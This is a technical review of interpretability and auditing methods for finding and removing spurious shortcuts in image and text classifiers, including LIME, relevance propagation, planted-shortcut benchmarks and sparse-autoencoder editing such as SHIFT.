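The researchers rate this work slightly below a halfway progress report from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. AI agents carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The lead researcher thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. The language result is easy to check, but the exact ranking of the 37 features is less trustworthy.

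### Cues that nobody proposes

Having a language model propose the rules widens the search but still misses some cues. On CivilComments, UNMASK's rules covered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, and missed "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava also point out that topic and style can't be written as a fixed rule about the text, so their method can't detect them. They therefore can't tell whether the one RewardBench2 subset with no findings is free of cues or contains cues that their rules can't express. The country and city categories that BERT learned would also be hard to write as a rule, because it would need to list every place name. Searches of post-training data with sparse autoencoders take their candidates from a model's activations instead of from written rules.

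## Attribution methods and trials with planted shortcuts

An *attribution method* scores how much each part of an input contributed to one prediction. An auditor who uses one doesn't have to suspect a particular cue beforehand, because every word or pixel gets a score. But someone still has to notice from the scores that something is wrong.

### LIME

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the 20 Newsgroups posts, needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any classifier. To explain one prediction about a text, it makes many copies of the text, deletes a random selection of words from each, and records the model's output for every copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts these outputs from which words are still present. The formula minimises

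$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

where *f*(*z*) is the model's output for copy *z*, *g*(*z*) is the formula's prediction, and *π*(*z*) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. The formula may use only a few words, so that a person can read it. For images, LIME greys out patches of the picture instead of deleting words.

Suppose a spam filter gives an email a spam probability of 0.90. Removing the mail server's name lowers the probability to 0.55, removing the word "refund" lowers it to 0.80, and removing both lowers it to 0.45. The formula 0.45 + 0.35 × server + 0.10 × refund, where each variable is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not, matches all four results. LIME would therefore rank the server's name well above "refund".

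Real models are rarely this close to linear. Suppose the server also adds the word "relay", and either word alone keeps the probability at 0.90, while removing both lowers it to 0.45. If all four copies count equally, the best-fitting line gives each word a weight of 0.225. LIME can therefore reveal a duplicated cue that deleting one word at a time would miss. But LIME counts the copies nearest the original most heavily, and those still contain at least one of the two words. The more heavily it counts them, the closer both words' weights get to zero.

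Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether such explanations help people notice a shortcut. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two errors in which it labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier before and after seeing which image patches LIME had highlighted.

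| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Nearly half of the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation, probably because they could guess it from the two mistakes. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Still, the change is large, and the explanations probably helped for a big, visible cue like snow.

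### Relevance propagation and the horse photographs

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* uses the model's internals. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions*. It starts with the model's score for one class and passes this score backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each one contributed:

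$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\,R_k$$

Here *a<sub>j</sub>* is the activation of unit *j*, *w<sub>jk</sub>* is the weight from unit *j* to unit *k* in the next layer, and *R* is the relevance of a unit.

Take a tiny network with two inputs, "tag" and "horse", which both equal 1. Hidden unit A computes 3 × tag + 1 × horse = 4, and hidden unit B computes 2 × horse = 2. The output is 2A + B = 10. Going backwards, A receives 8 of the 10 and B receives 2. The tag supplied three quarters of A's value, so it gets 6. The horse gets the other 2 from A and all 2 from B, which makes 4. The total is still 10. (Negative weights complicate this, because contributions that nearly cancel leave a tiny denominator and huge shares. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions separately.)

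In *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016), Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues applied the method to two classifiers for Pascal VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with objects from 20 classes. One was a linear classifier on *Fisher vectors*, a hand-designed summary of how small patches of an image differ from typical patches. The other was a deep network. Both recognised horses well, but the Fisher-vector classifier's relevance was often concentrated on a photographer's tag in the lower left corner, which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried. The deep network's relevance was on the horse and its rider.

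In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) confirmed this by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's decision for "horse" but left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a sports car changed the Fisher-vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they show how the tag affects the output. They don't show that deep networks generally resist such tags. This network had trained on a much larger photo collection before it saw any Pascal VOC pictures, which probably gave it good features for horses.

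The 2019 paper also introduced *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy) so that a person doesn't have to look through thousands of heatmaps. SpRAy computes a heatmap for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size, and groups similar ones with a clustering algorithm. A person then looks at a few maps from each group. The Fisher-vector classifier's horse pictures formed four groups. In one, the relevance was on a horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other surroundings. In the remaining two it was on the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The tag pictures' split into two groups suggests that SpRAy depends on where the relevance falls. If each photographer had put the tag in a different place, it might not have formed a group.

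### Planted words

Researchers found the tag because it stood out on a heatmap, but finding it doesn't show how many other cues went unnoticed. An experimenter who plants a cue knows the right answer and can measure how often a method misses it.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this for text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They used film reviews from SST-2 and IMDB, and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. They added examples to each dataset in which made-up tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In another, that token determined the label only if a second one was also present. In the most elaborate version, the order of two tokens determined the label, and neither token predicted it alone.

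They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in sequence. Both learned the planted rules, scoring at least 99.7% on test examples where only the planted tokens predicted the label. Models without this training scored 50% on those examples. On the original test sets, the planted rules lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so ordinary testing would have missed them.

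Bastings and colleagues then ranked the tokens of each test example by their scores. If the shortcut had two tokens, they counted how many of the top two were planted. They compared LIME with three gradient-based methods. A gradient measures how much the output would change if the numbers representing a token changed slightly, and the simplest method uses the overall size of this gradient. *Gradient times input* multiplies the gradient by those numbers and adds up the results. (In the tiny network above, it gives the same 6 and 4 as relevance propagation.) *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one.

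The table shows the share of planted tokens at the top of the ranking, averaged over the three datasets. The results for LIME and integrated gradients use settings that worked well for each model.

| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
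| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Gradient size was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. A score near 0.5 on a two-token rule may also mean that the method regularly finds one token but ranks the other low. On the toxicity data, an auditor using gradient size on the LSTM would have had to read 26 tokens down the list, on average, to find both tokens of the token-in-context rule.

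The results also depended on each method's settings. For BERT on SST-2, integrated gradients found the single planted token 71% of the time when the blank input consisted of mask tokens and 29% when it consisted of zeros. Increasing the number of copies LIME used from 100 to 3,000 raised its score on ordered pairs in IMDB from 0.44 to 0.71.

These results all come from a single training run, so small differences mean little. But the reversal between BERT and the LSTM is too large and too consistent across datasets to be an accident of one run, so an auditor has no default method. Bastings and colleagues suggest planting a shortcut of the suspected type in a model like the one under audit, then auditing with whichever method finds it.

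Even when a method ranks the tokens perfectly, the reader still has to work out how they form the shortcut. If the shortcut is an ordered pair, the same two tokens are highlighted in either order, so the highlights don't show that order matters. Bastings and colleagues planted only shortcuts made of particular tokens, because highlights are poorly suited to showing features such as word overlap or grammar.

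### Tags, stripes and blur

Bastings and colleagues knew which tokens to look for. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would help someone who didn't know what to look for.

In one study, researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In each task, they added a cue to the images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network used the cue, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% switched for each of the cues.

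They tested four ways of making heatmaps, though not LIME or relevance propagation. Three of these were the plain gradient, a smoothed version called SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients. The fourth, guided backpropagation, discards negative values as it passes the gradient backwards. To compare heatmaps, they used SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for bone age:

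| Heatmaps compared | Tag, three gradient methods | Tag, guided backprop. | Blur, three gradient methods | Blur, guided backprop. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on images with the cue, and a map showing only the cue | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Spurious and normal networks, images without the cue | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| Spurious and normal networks, images with the cue | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |
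| Normal network on images with the cue, and a map showing only the cue | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 | not given | not given |

The top row shows what happens when the auditor already suspects the cue and picks images that contain it. The heatmaps mostly marked the tag but not the blur. (An appendix table gives much higher blur values, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what looks like the same comparison under a different name. The exact blur figures are therefore doubtful.)

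The bottom row shows false alarms. When a normal network was given a tagged image, its heatmap still resembled the tag, although the network did not use it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient's map was closer to the tag for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it.

The second row simulates an auditor who has only images without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the heatmaps would not alert this auditor. Their numbers support this less clearly than the team suggests, because a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is weak on their own scale, meaning that the two networks' maps did look different. But a real auditor has no normal network to compare with, and two normal networks trained from different starting points might differ as much.

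Adebayo and colleagues also tested *concept activation vectors*, a method known as TCAV. The auditor collects images that show some concept, such as the wrist, and trains a probe to recognise it from the network's activations. The method then measures how a class score changes when the activations move in the probe's direction. When the researchers included the planted cues as concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When a cue wasn't included, the scores for the other concepts didn't reveal it. The researchers also tried generating concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. This isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

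The last test used people. About half of the 200 participants had trained a model before. They rated how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and only some of them had received a warning about possible spurious cues. One group saw no explanations. The others saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, or the training images with the most influence on each prediction. These are the median ratings:

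| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who had both a warning and the TCAV scores rejected the spurious classifier. Heatmaps made people a little more doubtful, since the median rating for the spurious classifier was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 without explanations. But a 3, the middle of the scale, would probably not stop anyone from deploying the classifier. The students in the husky study did much better, perhaps because snow is easy to recognise and the two mistakes had already suggested that the classifier relied on it.

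### Does the explanation contain the answer?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They replaced the human auditor with a second classifier, which takes one explanation and predicts whether the network behind it relies on a shortcut. The score is this classifier's accuracy, so 50% means that it did no better than chance.

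One trial planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes. For each cue, the trial used 100 networks trained to rely on it and 100 that didn't. A detector learned from the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and was tested on the other 30 of each.

| Explanation | dSprites, square | dSprites, stripe | dSprites, noise | 3dshapes, square | 3dshapes, stripe | 3dshapes, noise |
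|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Influential images | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Extracted concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

Every kind of explanation beat chance. On 3dshapes, the heatmap detector was at least 98% accurate even on images that lacked the cue and belonged to unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see nothing suspicious in those heatmaps.

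Their work does undermine part of the earlier paper. In a toy test, they used Adebayo and colleagues' measure for known cues to score heatmaps of pure noise. The noise scored 0.965, while an ideal heatmap scored 1.000. Because the measure barely distinguished a perfect explanation from a useless one, its scores are weak evidence about real explanations. But the user study didn't depend on this measure, and it also found that people who weren't warned failed to reject the spurious classifier.

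I don't think the two main findings conflict. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person who doesn't know the cue can find it from an explanation. Cardozo and colleagues asked whether explanations differ systematically between networks with and without a shortcut. They trained their detector on 140 labelled networks, half of which relied on the same cue as the networks it later had to catch. An auditor with one new model has no comparable set of labelled networks. The detector also gives only a yes or no answer, so it doesn't identify the cue.

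The detector may have succeeded on unrelated images because it recognised some general trace of training on altered data, rather than reliance on the cue. Training it on squares and stripes and then testing it on networks that rely on noise would be a much better test of whether it can find unknown cues.

### Comparing whole datasets

Heatmaps are limited in these trials because people have to interpret them one image at a time and can't recognise a cue they can't see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a method that replaces this inspection with a statistic computed over a whole test set.

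Suppose a hospital worries that its network for detecting fluid around the lungs relies on the patient's sex, which people can't reliably point to in an X-ray. The auditor trains two more networks, one for the same diagnosis on data balanced by sex, and one that predicts sex. OSCAR divides the images into blocks, ranks the blocks in each image by their average heatmap value, and takes each block's median rank over all images. This gives one ranking for each network. The main statistic is a partial correlation,

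$$\rho=\operatorname{corr}(e_{\text{audited}},\,e_{\text{sex}})$$

where each *e* is the part of a network's ranking that the balanced network's ranking doesn't predict. A high value means that the audited network and the sex predictor favour the same regions for reasons that the diagnosis alone doesn't explain.

Achara and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of faces. For the faces, the task was to recognise blond hair. The training set had 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men who weren't blond, but only 25 blond men and 25 women who weren't blond. The partial correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97 for the faces and between 0.76 and 0.92 for the X-rays. It fell as they added more of the rare combinations, as it should when the shortcut weakens.

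They also used a probe to read gender from the activations. For one type of network, the probe's AUC was 0.982 when the training data were heavily skewed and 0.972 when they were balanced, although the network trained on balanced data did far better in its worst group. Both networks contained the information, but only the one trained on skewed data relied on it heavily, and the probe's AUC barely reflected that difference.

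OSCAR also maps the blocks that contribute most to the correlation. Reducing their influence at test time raised one face classifier's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%, while shuffled maps left it at about 21% on average. On the chest X-rays, one network gained four points and the other got slightly worse.

OSCAR requires roughly aligned images and a label for the suspected attribute. An auditor with that label can already measure worst-group accuracy, so it mainly adds the location of the cue. Its significance test shuffles the blocks as if they were independent, but neighbouring blocks tend to have similar values, so the test probably overstates significance.

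ICON decomposition deals with the false alarms that come from testing one concept at a time. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, point out that probes and concept activation vectors can flag income, for example, merely because it correlates with sex. ICON instead analyses all the labelled concepts together with the outcome, and divides up the variance in a layer's activations:

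$$\sum_k \text{share explained by concept } k+\text{unexplained share}=1$$

ICON treats the outcome as one of the concepts. Where concepts overlap, it assigns the shared variance to the one with the strongest link to the activations. Suppose sex explains 30% of the variance by itself, income explains 12% by itself, and the two together explain 31%. Separate tests would report 30% and 12%, while ICON would give sex 30% and income 1%.

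Rane and colleagues tested ICON with planted artifacts. They pasted a microscope-lens effect into photographs of skin lesions and trained ten networks, varying the proportion of melanomas with the effect from 0% to 90%. Across these networks, ICON's share for the effect, relative to the other concepts, rose from about zero to 43% at the output. They then audited the network that had never seen the effect, using data in which the effect correlated with melanoma. ICON gave the effect less than 1% in the last two layers, however strong the correlation was, while a linear probe gave it up to 12%.

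They also audited a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex. After they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The retraining used only part of the data, which may explain some of the fall, but the result is consistent with ICON's attribution.

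The rule for shared variance reduces false alarms but can miss cues that the model uses. If a model relies on two closely related cues, the weaker one may get almost no credit. If a cue appears with nearly every positive case, its credit could go to the outcome instead, so the audit data should include many cases where the cue appears without the outcome or the outcome without the cue.

ICON can't identify a concept that nobody has supplied, but unlike the other methods, it indicates how much is missing. Rane and colleagues tested a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan, supplying 30 concepts as well as the person's true age. Age explained about 77% of the variance in the network's estimates, and about 22% remained unexplained. The unexplained part could come from a concept missing from the list, or from a listed concept that the network encodes in a way a linear method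 can't detect. To investigate it, an auditor would have to think of more concepts and label them, or get candidates from the network's activations, for example with a sparse autoencoder.

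## Removing shortcuts by editing a model's internal features

An auditor can find candidate cues by splitting a network's activations into many parts and working out what each part responds to.

### Bird feeders and hummingbirds

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, did this for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The last layer of their network before the output has 2,048 neurons. To score an image for the class "hummingbird", the network multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight and adds up the results. The team collected these weighted activations for every training photograph of a class and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the photographs differed most. This splits the class score into a sum,

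$$\text{score}(x)=\text{constant}+\sum_{l}\alpha_l(x)$$

where *α<sub>l</sub>*(*x*) is the amount that component *l* adds to the score of image *x*.

Nobody could look at 2,048 components for each of 1,000 classes. For the 128 components with the most variation, the team started from a plain grey image and altered it to make that component as large as possible. They kept the ten components whose altered images the network most confidently assigned to the class. (This needs a network trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input. With an ordinary network, the altered images would look like noise.)

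A researcher then looked at each component's altered image, the five training photographs where the component had the highest values, and heatmaps for all six. If these images consistently showed something other than the class object, the researcher marked the component as spurious. This took about 45 seconds per class and about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person checked the 337 marked components and kept 322, from 230 classes. For example, one hummingbird component responded to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the hummingbird training photographs. Others responded to graffiti for "freight car", eucalyptus leaves for "koala" and water jets for "fireboat".

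To check these findings, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for web photographs that showed the cue without the class object. Four ImageNet models labelled photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", including some with bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The photographs were unedited, so clumsy editing can't explain the result. But the team used the components to find the photographs, so the result shows that the cue alone can be enough to produce the label, but not how often this happens.

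Because the score is a sum, one can also repair the model by subtracting a spurious component's contribution whenever it is positive. If the feeder contributes 3 of a hummingbird score of 8, the corrected score is 5. Neuhaus and colleagues report that this made models less reliant on the spurious cues and barely changed their test accuracy. The labelling rule probably misses some cues, though, because it requires an object that a person can recognise, and a blurred background or an overall colour might not qualify.

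### From neurons to latents

Principal component analysis can't find more directions than there are neurons, and the directions have to be at right angles to each other. Language models seem to store more features than they have neurons, in overlapping directions, which researchers call *superposition*. As a result, a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) describe an influential neuron in a model that classified biographies. It responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and also to words containing capital letters or numbers. They couldn't tell whether it helped the model detect a person's job or their gender.

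A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) looks for a larger set of directions, called *latents*, of which only a few are active at a time. It rewrites an activation vector *x* as

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x)$$

where *v<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of latent *i*, *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is its strength on this input, *b* is a constant, and *ε*(*x*) is the error, meaning whatever the latents fail to reproduce. Training minimises

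$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

where *x̂* is the reconstruction without the error. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the latents.

Suppose a model has two neurons but stores three features: female words in the direction (0.6, 0.8), nursing in (1, 0) and academia in (0, 1). The first neuron responds to female words and nursing, and the second to female words and academia, so neither responds to gender alone. One biography produces the activation (2.7, 0.9). An SAE with these three latents could encode it as female words at strength 1 and nursing at strength 2, which gives (2.6, 0.8) and leaves an error of (0.1, 0.1). Nursing at 2.6 and academia at 0.8 would give the same reconstruction. The penalty is lower for the first encoding because its strengths add up to 3.0 instead of 3.4.

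The auditor ablates the latent for female words by subtracting (0.6, 0.8) and leaving everything else unchanged, including the error. The result is (2.1, 0.1), which keeps the whole nursing signal. Setting the first neuron to zero would have deleted that signal.

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs at many points inside Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model, using about 2 billion tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 latents for every number in the activation vector. According to their appendix, the SAEs' error accounted for 1% to 17% of the variance in the activations, depending on the location (the main text gives 15% as the upper end).

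Training sets each latent's direction but doesn't label it. To describe a latent, a person reads the passages that activate it most strongly and checks which tokens the model predicts differently when it is ablated. Marks and colleagues had people rate how interpretable such evidence was on a scale from 0 to 100. The latents that mattered most to the biography classifier averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for randomly chosen latents and 36.0 for the most important neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have found the latents harder to interpret. A high rating means only that a rater saw a pattern in the examples, and the latent may also respond to other things.

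### Male professors and female nurses

Marks and colleagues used these latents in a method called SHIFT to remove a shortcut from a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. No statistic computed from these labels could separate the shortcut from the task, and the set had no male nurses or female professors on which to measure worst-group accuracy.

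The classifier was a linear probe on Pythia-70M's activations, averaged over the whole biography. SHIFT first estimates each latent's effect on the classifier, defined as the change in the log probability of the correct label when the latent is set to zero. Rerunning the model for every latent would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects with integrated gradients, applied to latents instead of words. This left 67 latents with a large enough effect.

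They then read the evidence for each one and decided whether it was relevant to the task. They removed a latent that responded to female words in biographies of women and made the model more likely to predict "husband" and "née", but kept one that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). In total, they judged 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant and ablated them. As an optional last step, they retrained the probe on the same biographies with those latents still ablated.

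The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so 50% means its answers are unrelated to gender.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
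| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 latents ablated, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first two columns show where the improvement came from. Let *a* be the accuracy on people who fit the training pattern and *c* the accuracy on male nurses and female professors. The two halves are the same size, so profession accuracy is (*a* + *c*)/2 and gender accuracy is (*a* + 1 − *c*)/2. Solving for *a* and *c* gives

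$$a=P+G-0.5,\qquad c=P-G+0.5$$

where *P* and *G* are the two accuracies. The original classifier was right on 99.3% of the people who fit the pattern and 24.5% of the others. SHIFT changed these to 92.5% and 84.5%. It lost some accuracy where gender had been helpful and gained far more where gender had been misleading.

Human judgement worked at least as well as labelled data for choosing which latents to remove. Ablating the 55 latents that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced set gave the same profession accuracy as ablating the latents chosen by human judgement, but a lower worst-group accuracy. Ablating neurons worked much less well, even when the team used balanced data to choose them.

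The concept bottleneck is a simpler alternative that doesn't need an SAE. It scores each biography by its similarity to 20 words related to the two jobs, such as "hospital", "nurse", "tenure" and "dissertation", and predicts the job from those 20 scores alone. Whoever builds it has to know that the job is the intended signal, but doesn't have to identify gender as the shortcut. It removed much of the gender bias, although less than SHIFT did.

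### How much had the auditors already known?

Marks and colleagues describe SHIFT as working even when nobody knows the cue in advance, but they knew the cue was gender when they judged the latents. Gender was also easy to recognise, because many of the latents responded to pronouns or first names. Someone who didn't know what to look for would probably still have noticed dozens of these in a list of 67, but might have missed a cue that looks like part of the task, such as a writing style more common on university websites. A blind test, in which one team plants a cue and another reads the latents, would separate the method's contribution from what the auditors already knew.

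The SAE's reconstruction error is another gap. It isn't made of latents, so nobody can interpret it, and ablation leaves it in place. In a separate experiment on grammar, removing some of the errors badly disrupted Pythia-70M, so they must contain information that the model uses. They could also contain a shortcut. For gender, the retraining step is good evidence against this. Gender still predicted the label perfectly in the training data, so retraining would have favored using any gender information left in the activations, yet the retrained probe's gender accuracy was only 52.0%. This doesn't rule out the same problem for a rarer cue, which an SAE might reproduce less well.

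SHIFT also ignores latents whose individual effects are small. It could therefore miss a cue that is spread over many weak latents but still influences the classifier, as with the ten header words that share one weight.

### Scoring the removal

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark for SAEs, called *spurious correlation removal*. The score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

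$$S=\frac{A_{\text{ablated}}-A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{original}}}$$

Each *A* is profession accuracy on balanced data, and *A*<sub>balanced</sub> belongs to a classifier trained on such data. For the original SHIFT experiment,

$$S=\frac{88.5-61.9}{93.0-61.9}=\frac{26.6}{31.1}\approx 0.86$$

The 55 neurons score 0.44 and the concept bottleneck scores 0.69. Replacing profession accuracy with worst-group accuracy lowers SHIFT's score to 0.76.

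The benchmark also replaces the human reader. In one version, a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is given the evidence for each latent and rates how strongly the latent relates to gender and to profession. Karvonen and colleagues compared its ratings with their own labels for 60 examples, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, even after they refined the instructions using hand-labelled examples. The model often missed real connections between a latent and a concept.

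The faster version, which has no reader, trains a probe to detect the cue and then ablates the latents that affect the probe most. On Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, both versions separated newer SAE designs from the original one, and scores before and after the language model's filtering had a correlation of 0.81. The faster version is convenient for comparing SAEs, but it requires labels for the cue. A high score therefore shows that an SAE can isolate a cue somebody has already named, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

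### SHIFT on larger language models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the professor and nurse experiment on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Classifier | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 92.4% | 90.3% |
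| Concept bottleneck | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Probe on a few latents | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.7% | 90.5% |

Ablation alone worked much less well than on Pythia-70M. Profession accuracy rose only from 69.6% to 72.8% on the smaller Gemma model and from 70.8% to 77.1% on the larger one, for removal scores of about 0.13 and 0.25. Gender accuracy fell to between 51% and 53%, so the edits did remove the shortcut. But accuracy on the people who fit the training pattern also fell, by the calculation above, from 99% to about 74% on the smaller model and 80% on the larger. (This assumes that Yin and colleagues measured gender accuracy as Marks and colleagues did, which is likely because they reuse the same figures for Pythia-70M.)

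Retraining raised profession accuracy to 94.2% and 96.0%, so the edited activations still contained plenty of information about people's jobs. The original classifiers had probably given that information little weight because gender was enough. A classifier may hardly learn the task if a shortcut leaves few training errors to correct, and deleting the shortcut afterwards can't repair it.

The number of latents people had to read for SHIFT grew slowly with model size, from 49 in Pythia-70M to 65 in Gemma-2-2B and 71 in Gemma-2-9B. Yin and colleagues' own method, which finds important latents by sparse regression on one layer, selected slightly fewer latents and ran about eight times faster on the largest model, not counting the time people spent reading. But on Gemma-2-9B, the concept bottleneck had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than retrained SHIFT. For a task as easy to describe as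 telling nurses from professors, naming the intended signal may be enough.

### Editing image representations

CLIP, a vision-language model, converts images and captions into vectors that can be compared. It can classify a photograph by picking the caption with the closest vector, for example "a photo of a celebrity with dark hair" or "a photo of a celebrity with blonde hair". In *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026) used SAE latents to remove spurious cues from the image vectors without retraining CLIP.

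In the version called DIAL, the user names the cue, for example "male" and "female". The method picks latents that point in a similar direction to the cue's caption and are more active on images that match it. In DIAL+, the user names nothing. The method looks for latents whose removal changes a prediction, and counts how often each one does so on images that lie unusually far from others with the same predicted class. It treats the most frequent latents as the cue. These are the worst-group accuracies:

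| Images | Model | Unedited | DIAL | DIAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, hair colour | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 83.4% |
| Celebrities, hair colour | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 73.4% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Waterbirds | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 52.8% | 42.3% |
| Waterbirds | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| Satellite photographs | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 18.1% | 19.9% | 19.2% |
| Skin lesions | BiomedCLIP | 42.2% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
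| COVID-19 X-rays | BiomedCLIP | 44.8% | 48.3% | 48.3% |

DIAL+ did nearly as well as DIAL in most rows, which is encouraging for removing cues that nobody has named. But on Waterbirds, DIAL+ raised the larger CLIP model's score by 37 points and the smaller model's by less than one point. An existing method that only averages captions reached 60.3% on the smaller model. The COVID-19 figures match 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29, so that gain may come from a single image.

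DIAL+ also removes latents without a person judging which ones belong to the task. A latent whose removal changes many predictions could respond to the bird as easily as to the water, and the method removes it either way. Higher worst-group accuracy suggests that it mostly removed the right latents, but an auditor who couldn't name the cue couldn't use this check.

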